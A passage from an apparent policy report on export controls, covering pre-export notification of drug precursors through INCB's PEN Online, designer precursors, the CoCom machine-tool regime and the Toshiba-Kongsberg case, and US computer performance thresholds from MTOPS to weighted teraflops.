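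Indonesia has 15 working days to reply. If it warns that the order may be meant for making illicit drugs and the German authority finds reasonable grounds for suspicion, the authority must refuse the permit. If Indonesia does not reply, the German authority may allow the shipment. The permit travels with the goods, is valid for at most six months, and can be revoked if suspicions arise later.

Other countries allow less time. Australian exporters must submit the notice at least five working days before shipment, according to the Office of Drug Control's *Pre-export notification*. Export licences there normally last three years, so officials vet the trader occasionally but look at each consignment separately.

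INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports that importing authorities have viewed 85 per cent of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, which leaves about 75,000 unread. INCB is particularly concerned about African authorities that have registered but do not regularly read their notices. If the importing country does not respond, the only check is whatever the exporting country does on its own.

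A false reply to a notice can do more harm than no reply. INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025) describes a case from January 2024, when France gave notice of 500 kilograms of ephedrine and 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. The French and Libyan companies both appeared to be new to the trade. Libyan officials found that the import permit was forged and objected in PEN Online within the time allowed. But the French authorities had already released the goods after receiving an email, supposedly from Libya's health ministry, that confirmed the order. They would have seen the objection if they had ignored the email and waited for the reply in PEN Online. The shipment never reached Libya, and INCB believes it was diverted inside the EU.

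### The size of the system

Exporting countries sent about 34,400 notices through PEN Online in the year to November 2024. INCB counted nearly 28,000 actual shipments for 2024, which suggests that some notices never led to a shipment. The number of planned shipments was similar in 2025, at more than 34,000, according to Mishra's UN News report, *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*.

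Published counts of the countries taking part range from 65 to more than 190, because they measure different things.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 191 | States that had joined the 1988 convention by November 2024 |
| 122 | Governments that had formally asked to receive notices |
| 169 | Countries and territories with access to PEN Online (170 by July 2025) |
| 145 | Countries and territories that used it almost daily |
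| 65 | Countries and territories that sent notices in the year to November 2024 |
| More than 190 | Countries and territories that "cooperated" through the system in 2025, according to UN News |

The last figure cannot be the number of registered users, which was about 170. It probably includes countries that appear in the system only as destinations. In the year to November 2024, exporters gave notice of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine shipments to 179 countries and territories, more than had access to PEN Online. The best measure of active participation is 145.

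### Shipments the notices stopped

In the year to November 2024, importing countries objected to roughly 2,750 notices, or 8 per cent, up from 5 per cent the year before. Most objections concerned paperwork, and the authorities later released most of the shipments. A few cases look more serious. India reported stopping eight shipments of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine in 2023, totalling more than two tonnes. Two of them, together nearly a tonne, were bound for Yemen on import permits that the proper office had not issued. In May 2024 Kenya objected to 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine from India because the buyer had no permit.

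In the largest case that INCB has publicised, authorities used PEN Online in March 2025 to stop three tonnes of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor. UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) estimates that this amount could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. The chemical had entered Table I only in December 2024, so a few months earlier the convention would not have required notice.

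These cases do not show how many diversions the system prevents. Only nine governments gave INCB information about stopped shipments for 2023, and most of those shipments had administrative problems. INCB also knows of other shipments that governments stopped on evidence of diversion but did not report. And no one can count the traffickers who never placed an order because they expected a check.

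### Why notice suits mostly harmless goods

Notice works well for goods where a large share of trade is legitimate, because shipments go ahead unless someone objects. The exporting government sends a short description of the shipment to the importing government, which can often settle the matter by checking its own files for the company's permit. The exporting government therefore does not have to judge a foreign company from a distance. The 65 exporting countries sent an average of about 530 notices each, or roughly two per working day, although the large exporters sent many more.

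False alarms are bound to be common in a mostly harmless trade, but they do little damage because an objection delays only one shipment, whereas a ban on the buyer or the country would stop many.

The EU also sets stricter rules for more sensitive chemicals, much as the chemical weapons treaty does with its schedules. Exports of the most sensitive precursors always need notice and a permit, while exports of bulk chemicals such as solvents need them only for certain destinations. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports about 4,000 active licences or registrations to trade in precursors in the EU.

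The check depends on how well the importing country knows its own firms. Romania told INCB that it needed one tonne of raw ephedrine in 2021 and more than eight tonnes in 2022. Police then broke up a ring that had made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine, using tablets from a Romanian company that had formulated them so that the precursor was easy to extract. Romania cut its estimate to zero. INCB suspects that the company's orders had inflated the estimate. If so, an exporting country that consulted it would have mistaken the traffickers' demand for legitimate need.

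Notices also don't cover what happens inside a factory. An Indian drug company made 3.96 million capsules for South Sudan that should each have contained 120 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, but tests on samples found none. Police arrested the director on charges of diverting the missing 475 kilograms. The convention does not control medicines of this kind, although the EU requires firms to give notice before exporting them.

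### Designer precursors

Traffickers have mostly avoided the system by using chemicals that are not in the tables. A designer precursor is a close chemical relative of a controlled precursor, made specifically to get round the controls and usually with no recognised lawful use. The laboratory converts it into the controlled chemical and then makes the drug as before. Chip designers later responded to American export limits in a comparable way, with processors that fell just below the threshold.

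The substitutes for P-2-P, a controlled precursor of amphetamine and methamphetamine, show how quickly traffickers switch to uncontrolled chemicals. Governments added the substitute APAAN to Table I in 2014, APAA in 2019 and MAPA in 2020. Traffickers largely abandoned all three for the esters of P-2-P methyl glycidic acid. In 2023 authorities seized almost 56 tonnes of these esters, enough for about 15 tonnes of amphetamine or methamphetamine. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted in March 2024 to control them, and the decision took effect that December.

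The treaty's own test causes part of the delay. INCB must find that laboratories use a chemical frequently before it can recommend listing it, so traffickers normally get some use out of a new substitute first.

Notice can do little to control designer precursors, even after governments list them, because there is no regular trade in these chemicals. There are no lawful importers to confirm orders, and smugglers will not announce theirs. Listing a chemical still acts almost as a ban, because it gives officers grounds to seize it. Enforcement is also simpler in one respect, since officials do not need to separate lawful buyers from criminals. The difficulty for governments is describing a chemical before someone makes it.

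Several countries now control whole families of precursors at once. China has controlled three groups by naming, for each, an acid and all its esters, while the UN tables name only some of these chemicals. Canada extended its listing of the fentanyl precursor 4-piperidone to the chemical's derivatives and analogues. The European Commission reports similar changes by the United States, Argentina and Mexico. The UN took a step in this direction in 2024 by listing 16 designer precursors from two families together. Family listings leave traffickers fewer gaps, but they are harder to apply than a list of names because a customs officer must work out whether an unfamiliar molecule belongs to the family. INCB has therefore compiled a list of related chemicals for officials and industry.

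### Voluntary notice for ordinary chemicals

Drug laboratories also use unlisted chemicals with very large lawful markets, and governments cannot treat these as contraband. In October 2022 INCB opened a second system, PEN Online Light, for these chemicals. It works like the original, except that exporting countries take part voluntarily. In its first two years, 15 governments sent almost 1,700 notices to 66 countries and territories. The recipients objected to about 13 per cent, mostly shipments of acetic acid, caustic soda and GBL, an industrial solvent that is also a drug precursor. By July 2025 the total had reached 2,400 notices.

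Fifteen exporting governments cover only part of the trade, so a trafficker can buy elsewhere. China has gone further than voluntary notice. In May 2024 it added 24 chemicals not controlled internationally to a list of chemicals that exporters may not ship to certain countries without a letter of non-objection. If the importing government does not answer, the sale cannot go ahead. This protects countries that do not read their notices, but a slow office can also hold up legitimate trade.

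### The European reform

EU law currently sorts listed precursors into four categories, according to their role in making drugs and the extent of lawful trade. The Commission's proposal of 3 December 2025 would add a category for designer precursors, which have no known legitimate use apart from research and innovation, and a quicker way to list them. It would also automate several duties through a central electronic system and replace the separate regulations on trade inside the EU and trade with other countries with a single one. The Commission expects the savings to exceed the new costs of enforcement.

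Sorting chemicals by known use puts the strictest rules where they inconvenience the fewest people. But it depends on officials knowing every lawful use, and a chemical with none today may acquire one. The exception for research reduces this risk, but traffickers can claim it falsely, so someone will have to check the claims.

The Council of the EU sent the proposal to national delegations on 18 December 2025. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve it, and until they do, the existing regulations continue to apply.

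### Less diversion, no shortage of drugs

INCB has described diversion of precursors from lawful international trade as low. UN publicity in 2026 described diversion of lawfully made drugs as "very low" and diversion of one class, psychotropic substances, as having "virtually stopped". These stronger claims are about finished medicines, which governments control under other rules, and are not evidence about precursors.

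Some evidence supports the narrower claim. The INCB finds that diversions of P-2-P from lawful trade have been rare in recent years. Seizures of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine fell between 2012 and 2022, although methamphetamine seizures stayed high towards the end of that period. Traffickers would have little reason to commission new chemicals if they could easily buy the old ones. Some have gone back to extracting ephedrine from plants. The two tonnes of ephedrine that Dutch authorities seized at Rotterdam in 2023 came from wild or cultivated ephedra, via Afghanistan and Pakistan.

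Seizures are a poor guide, however, because they depend on how hard the police look. Seizures of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine rose to more than 15 tonnes in 2023, more than in the previous two years combined, and six countries accounted for nearly 95 per cent of the total. INCB could not yet say whether the long decline had ended.

Drugs remain plentiful. *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA), finds that availability in the EU remains high for every type of drug. In East and South-East Asia, authorities have reported record seizures of methamphetamine. The controls have probably raised traffickers' costs by pushing them from lawful suppliers to made-to-order chemicals, but not by enough to make drugs scarce. Even perfect checks on listed chemicals would miss much of the supply. In the year to November 2024, governments shared reports of more than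 500 incidents involving precursors or equipment, and only 18 of the 147 substances named were under international control.

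## Agreement among suppliers: machine tools

Machine tools were the hardest test of agreements among suppliers to refuse a sale. Such agreements are needed when the importing government is itself the customer that exporters fear. Advance notice of a drug precursor shipment is useful because the importing government also wants to keep the chemical from traffickers, but the Soviet government would not have objected to a shipment bound for its own shipyard. Only the countries that made the goods could stop it, and they had to refuse together, as the members of the Australia Group later tried to do with chemicals.

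### What the machines do and how lists sort them

A machine tool cuts metal to shape. A mill presses a spinning cutter against a block, a lathe spins the block against a cutter, and a grinder wears the surface down with an abrasive wheel. In a computer-controlled machine, a device called a numerical controller reads the shape from a program and drives the motors. Each direction in which the machine can move or turn the cutter or the workpiece is called an axis. A five-axis machine can move along three straight axes and turn around two more at the same time, so it can hold the cutter at the right angle to a twisted surface throughout the cut. On a machine with fewer axes, the operator has to stop and reposition the part, which takes time and introduces errors.

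Turbine blades and submarine propeller blades are both twisted surfaces whose exact curve governs how air or water flows over them, so a machine that can cut one can cut the other if it is large enough. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for BIS, listed aircraft, engine and car parts among the civilian uses of five-axis machines. Some buyers wanted them to make moulds for shoe soles or equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. The military uses included quiet propellers, gyroscope parts and components of nuclear weapons.

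Officials cannot tell by looking at a mill which of these it will make, but they can count the axes it moves together and measure its precision. The British control list uses both tests in *Category 2* (2020). Its measure of precision is repeatability, or how closely the machine returns to the same point when approaching from the same direction. The table gives the limits in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A machine needs a licence if it is at least this precise along any one of its straight axes.

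| Machine | Axes moved together | Axis under 1 m | Axis 1 m to under 4 m | Axis 4 m or longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lathe | 2 or more | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mill | 4 (three straight, one rotary) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mill | 5 or more | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Grinder | 3 or 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Grinder | 5 or more | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.0 |

A very long five-axis mill, the kind that can cut a ship's propeller, therefore needs a licence even if it is much less precise than a small one. Makers can measure five examples of a model and publish the average instead of testing every machine. If that figure only just exempts the model from control, they should confirm it every 18 months. The list also leaves out machines that can make only certain harmless products, such as crankshafts, jewellery parts and false teeth.

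These limits are fairly new. In 2009 American rules covered every five-axis mill, regardless of its accuracy. Watts and colleagues found that China and Taiwan could already make five-axis mills about as accurate as American ones, and recommended adding an accuracy limit. The British list had an accuracy limit by 2020.

### A committee without a treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It eventually had 17 members: the United States, most of NATO, Japan and Australia. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as resting on a gentlemen's agreement. Members kept unpublished lists of nuclear goods, arms and dual-use goods, and the permanent staff numbered about a dozen. A member that wanted to sell a sensitive item to the Soviet bloc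 needed the consent of all the others, but CoCom could not punish a member that sold without it.

In 1976 an American toolmaker, the Cyril Bath Company, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind when it learned that a French firm could supply similar machines, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom refused because France would not admit to having sold any, so the United States lost the order despite following the procedure. Investigators found that French firms had in fact exported such presses without consulting the committee.

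CoCom disbanded in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Many states adopt its common list of controlled goods. Its members include Russia, and it names no target countries. Members tell each other about some of their exports, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale, and the others have no veto. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno judge Wassenaar far looser than CoCom and describe it as essentially a forum for exchanging information.

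### The Leningrad contracts

The case that shook CoCom began in 1979 or early 1980, when a Soviet trade agency with links to the KGB sought large computer-controlled mills. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four mills for about $17 million. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian defence study, reports that each stood two storeys high and weighed 100 to 120 tonnes. They could move nine axes at once and cut propellers up to 11 metres across.

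The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, which had recently equipped a Soviet energy plant. Kongsberg's share was worth about $2 million.

At the time, CoCom allowed its members to sell the Soviet bloc only machines and controllers that moved two axes at once, so both firms falsified their papers. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model to an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg declared the two-axis version of its controller and shipped a nine-axis one. Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn export officials' attention, so Toshiba's usual broker, the large trading house C. Itoh, handled the sale.

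Smugglers usually sent such goods through a third country, but these firms named the true destination. They could do so because neither Japanese nor Norwegian customs had the means to inspect the contents of the crates. Officials checked the declared model against the list, and it was legal. Toshiba Machine delivered the mills to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984, and technicians from both firms helped install them. It also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis mills, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

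Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were breaking the rules by selling similar equipment. French officials later excused those sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

Kongsberg had its own reasons for breaking the export rules. Wicken found that its computer division was close to bankruptcy and specialised in advanced controllers it could not legally sell in the East, and that many European engineers saw the rules as protection for American industry. Norwegian police later established that the firm had illegally exported more than 100 controllers between 1974 and 1987. Most controlled three axes, one more than the limit, and made little difference to Soviet industry. Three orders for five-axis and nine-axis systems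 were more serious.

### Discovery, penalties and reforms

No inspector discovered the sale. Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, lost his job and reportedly threatened to expose the deal unless someone paid him. When nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they pieced the story together from a series of clues, and both accounts may be true.

Persuading Japan took much longer. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst who worked on the affair dates the first intelligence about the machines to the first half of 1986. Japan denied the allegations. The Pentagon tried again in December with better evidence, but Japan rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba. The Americans then presented their case at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, but Japan waited until April, after the story had reached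 the American press. By then, Wrubel reports, Toshiba Machine's managers had burned incriminating files. Lawyers hired by Toshiba concluded that top executives at the subsidiary had knowingly authorised the sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, a penalty that King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts at more than $100 million. C. Itoh lost the right to sell machine tools there for three months. The parent company's chairman and president resigned. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988, but only of supplying parts and software after the sale. Prosecutors could not charge anyone with selling the machines because a three-year time limit had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

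Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager with giving false information, and proposed extending its own time limit from two years to ten. Wrubel cites a count of six Norwegian export licensing officials, compared with 488 in the equivalent American office. Norway promised about 50 per cent more staff and random checks on firms' internal procedures. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, more than doubled its inspectors to 80, and gave its foreign ministry a say in decisions that MITI had previously made alone. Several large Japanese companies set up their own compliance departments.

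The American reaction was harsher. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. President Reagan's administration opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing in a paper in the CIA's archive that better controls in allied countries would do more good. Congress passed them anyway in August 1988. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company lost access to the American market for three years, and their parent companies lost federal contracts for the same period. CoCom had imposed no penalty, so the main deterrent for other firms was the fear of losing American customers.

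### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

Congress acted because it believed the sale had done enormous damage. Quiet submarines are harder to detect, and politicians said the new propellers had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO could once hear them from 200 miles away and now had to be within ten. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to restore its advantage. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

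Soviet submarines became much quieter in the 1980s, but Wicken collected several reasons to doubt that the machines were responsible. Propellers are only one source of noise, and in nuclear submarines the reactor pumps and engines probably mattered more. Norway's defence research institute also estimated that the noise had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate a twentyfold reduction takes about 13 years, so it would have happened by the early 1980s, before the Toshiba mills were in use. Several of the quieter classes entered service between 1981 and 1985, and their designers must have started work long before the sale.

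Soviet scientists had published the relevant research on propeller design between 1969 and 1974. The Soviet Union could also have made such propellers without the imported machines, by casting them and finishing the surface by hand, as American yards still largely did. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger blamed the machines, but the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame on John Walker, a naval warrant officer whose spy ring had told Moscow how easily the Americans could track its submarines.

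After comparing notes with American colleagues, Norwegian experts concluded that the mills mainly increased output. Finishing propellers by hand is slow, and the Soviet Union had some 300 submarines to equip. This seems the most plausible reading of the public evidence, but the acoustic measurements were secret, Wicken relied heavily on press reports, and Norway had an interest in playing down the harm. On the other side, the CIA analyst recalled that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines. The sale was a serious breach whether or not the larger claims were true, because it gave a rival navy a faster way to make propellers.

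### Lists grow, goods leak, partners quarrel

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, which they use to question current American controls on chips for China.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that control lists tend to grow because the line between civilian and military technology blurs, politicians turn to trade controls whenever a rival misbehaves, and no official wants to be the one who let something through. In 1976 a Pentagon panel argued that the United States should control know-how and the means of production rather than finished goods, which opened much of industry to control. In the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted limits on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. But this tendency can be resisted. Lind and Mastanduno say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list, and accuracy limits for five-axis mills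 later narrowed a broad rule.

Some controlled goods also reach the countries they are meant to be kept from. In the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents around the world were trying to obtain foreign technology. Governments also allowed many sales themselves. In the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration granted one that let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

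Partners disagree over export controls because they fear different things and sell different goods. In the early 1980s the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by applying American rules to goods made in Europe. European governments told their companies to ignore those rules, and France's foreign minister warned of the possible end of the Atlantic alliance. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan and South Korea, so Lind and Mastanduno expect worse disputes today.

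The most original point in Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* is that the Soviet Union made little use of the large amount of Western technology that got through the controls. Factory managers had to meet output quotas, and installing new equipment could make them miss those quotas. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had newer technology. One group of managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. A truck plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer.

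The Leningrad mills only partly fit this picture. The shipyard used them, but it needed a five-year contract for service and spare parts, with foreign technicians on site. A buyer that depends on the seller after delivery is easier to restrain than one that can run and copy the machine alone. Lind and Mastanduno argue that China is much closer to the second kind of buyer, and its successes in solar panels and batteries support their argument.

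### The delay CoCom bought

An embargo can slow a rival even if some goods get through. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded from a careful study of Soviet technology imports that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Galeev and Sastry go further and say that CoCom worked for all practical purposes.

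Mountain was judging his own policy, and nobody can say how far the Soviet Union would have fallen behind without an embargo, given how poorly it used what it had. The lead also shrank. Using documents from a KGB defector, the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American advantage in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That finding supports the case for controls as well as the case against them. If stolen and smuggled equipment narrowed the gap so quickly, the Soviet Union would probably have narrowed it sooner had it been free to buy. Similarly, if the Toshiba mills saved Soviet engineers seven to ten years on propellers, the rule against selling the mills had been causing a similar delay.

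### What became of American toolmakers

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the United States tightened its rules on machine tools in reaction to the sale. He says this put American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers, including China.

The American machine tool industry clearly declined. *We told you so* (2009), in the trade magazine American Machinist, put the American share of world production at 6 per cent. But the industry was in trouble before the scandal. In December 1986, months before the first press reports, the Reagan administration secured agreements from Japan and Taiwan to limit their machine tool exports to the United States, because imports were overwhelming American firms at home. Export controls cannot explain why American factories preferred Japanese machines.

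Licensing figures also suggest a modest direct effect. BIS handled 217 applications to export five-axis mills and grinders between 2001 and 2007. It approved 184, returned 30 (mostly because exporters had not supplied requested information) and refused three. Watts and colleagues also blamed a shortage of skilled workers, which was unrelated to export rules.

Lewis has a stronger case on China. Watts and colleagues found that the United States took longer than other Wassenaar members to process licences, especially for Chinese buyers, and that American firms were losing market share to European and Asian rivals, particularly South Korean ones. Application counts don't show how many customers went straight to a faster supplier. These differences in speed were possible because Wassenaar lets each member apply the common list at its own pace and judgement. The controls therefore probably cost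 American firms sales in a fast-growing market, but they didn't ruin the industry.

### Russia's machine tools since 2022

Russia is a member of Wassenaar and can block changes to the control list, which require consensus. Lind and Mastanduno report that it has obstructed updates and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others therefore imposed their bans on Russia outside the arrangement. In February 2024 they added computer-controlled machine tools and their parts to a joint list of the goods that Russia's arms industry most needs.

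China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor this coalition, and its makers took over much of the trade with Russia. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported, based on Russian customs declarations, that monthly Chinese deliveries of computer-controlled tools had risen about tenfold since the invasion. China's share of Russian imports of these tools rose from 12 to 57 per cent by July 2023. In April 2024 American officials said Russia had imported about $900 million of machine tools in the last quarter of 2023, nearly 70 per cent of them from China.

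Figures like these cover ordinary lathes as well as advanced mills, so they do not show how many machines would exceed the accuracy limits. Many Chinese machines also run on Japanese or German controllers, much as the Leningrad mills needed Norwegian ones. Western suppliers therefore have some control over the better machines, though a controller is far easier to smuggle than a 100-tonne mill. Some makers also fit devices that disable a machine if anyone moves it.

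Prices give a better idea of what the bans achieve. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by nearly 90 per cent on average, while prices for the same kinds of goods rose by about 9 per cent for other customers. Machine tools are only part of that trade, but this suggests that Russian arms makers can still buy them, at a much higher price.

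## Performance thresholds: from mainframes to AI chips

Computers improve so fast that a performance limit can be out of date within months, whereas an accuracy limit for machine tools, which improve slowly, can stay the same for years. In 1992 the United States required a licence to export any computer that could perform more than 195 million operations per second. Ten years later the limit for China and Russia was 190 billion. The government then changed how it measured computer performance, and in 2022 it introduced a separate set of limits for AI chips.

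All of these are performance thresholds, limits on a measured quantity such as calculating speed. Exports above the limit need a licence and exports below it generally do not.

### Why speed stands in for use

The same fast computer can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. Officials limit its speed because speed is somewhat related to military use: harder problems take more calculation, and many answers are useless if they come late. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that countries with data from past nuclear tests can simulate explosions on powerful computers, and so test less often and hide their progress. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 million operations per second.

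A limit on speed works when the slowest computer that can do a dangerous task is faster than any computer too common to control. If officials set the limit between the two, a weapons laboratory needs permission to get the computer it requires, and ordinary customers are unaffected. In 1995 a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments recommended basing the limits on important military applications, but accepted that some technology had spread too far to control.

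The gap can close in two ways. Ordinary products may get faster until they pass the limit, so that officials have to license office equipment. Buyers may also link several computers that each fall below it. Ten linked machines rated at 10,000 each can approach the power of one rated at 100,000, if the problem divides into parts that need little communication. For some tasks there was never a gap, such as designing the first atomic bombs, which engineers did with slide rules.

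Officials knew much more about the market than about military needs. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines government programmes for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the executive branch had studied what performance nuclear weapons work required, but had not done the same for other military uses in specific countries of concern.

### From 195 to 190,000

The American measure was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated it from a machine's specifications instead of timing the machine on a real task. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, had coordinated their exports under an agreement since 1984. When Washington raised its limit under that agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993 without Japan's consent, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

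In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers, based on their record on weapons proliferation, their relations with the United States and the risk of diversion. Sales to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America and parts of Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

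| Announced | Limit for Tier 3, in MTOPS | Limit for Tier 2, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (before the tiers) | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 (before the tiers) | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | 10,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | 20,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | 33,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | None; merged into Tier 1 |
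| January 2002 | 190,000 | None |

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit for a country such as China rose almost a thousandfold, equivalent to roughly doubling every year.

The 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a buyer in a Tier 3 country was military. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence. Congress responded that November by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The law also required checks after delivery. The president could raise the notification threshold, but only six months after explaining the decision to Congress.

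Under this arrangement, as with the notices for drug precursors, a sale could go ahead unless someone objected, though here the exporter's own government did the checking. GAO's *Export Controls* examined 938 proposed exports under the new procedure and found that most went ahead without a licence. The notice level rose to 6,500 MTOPS, then 12,500, then 28,000 from February 2001.

The six-month wait was awkward because new processors appeared every few months. CEPA describes a 1999 commercial in which Apple used the export rules to advertise its speed, showing tanks surrounding a "dangerous" Macintosh.

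Sales forecasts largely determined the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how officials chose 28,000 MTOPS that August. The fastest mass-market processor then scored between 3,000 and 4,000, and computer makers expected to sell a machine with eight newer processors, scoring 26,000, by early 2001. Officials set the limit slightly above that machine's score. In 2002 they repeated the process with Intel's new Itanium chip and set the limit at 190,000 MTOPS, the score of a popular server with 32 of these chips.

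The law required the president to report on every significant military use at each new level. The August 2000 report covered 22 uses, but an earlier study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that officials had just freed. The study included the caveat that this does not prove the applications needed such machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made a similar criticism of the January 2002 increase, because the president's justification focused on which computers were available.

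Raising the limit protected ordinary trade. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, while licence applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China that fiscal year came to $35 million. Desktop computers sold that year scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 190,000 affected very few sales. But it also denied China only the most powerful single machines.

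### Clusters

Even those machines mattered less than before, because engineers could link ordinary computers over a fast network to form a cluster. By May 1999 clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000 MTOPS set for a single computer the following year, and buyers could build them from parts that needed no licence. An Indian research centre had built its own cluster. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

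Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that operating a cluster was harder than building one. A supercomputer came with software that scheduled hundreds of separate problems and moved data between the processors, the disks and the archive. Without such software, staff had to do this by hand. A cluster also loses time whenever its computers wait for each other's results. The limit therefore made some work slower and more laborious, but nobody measured by how much.

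MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that delivered performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. The auditors suggested in 1998 that officials consider controlling computers based on the highest performance a buyer could upgrade them to. According to GAO, the departments studied a few alternatives, but not that one, and then dropped the matter.

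Three reviews in five months rejected the measure. GAO called the system ineffective in December 2000 and recommended a panel of experts to find a replacement. In February 2001 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said it preferred controls on software. In April a commission at CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that no measure of hardware would work and recommended ending the controls. Defenders replied that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

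By January 2001, Clinton had come to favor abolishing the controls, but he kept them because the 1997 law required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

### Weighted teraflops

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, and the United States switched to it in 2006. It counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that most scientific simulation needs. The formula is:

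adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The measure multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. The 2006 limit for countries such as China was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A computer with ordinary processors reached it at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75), and a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion.

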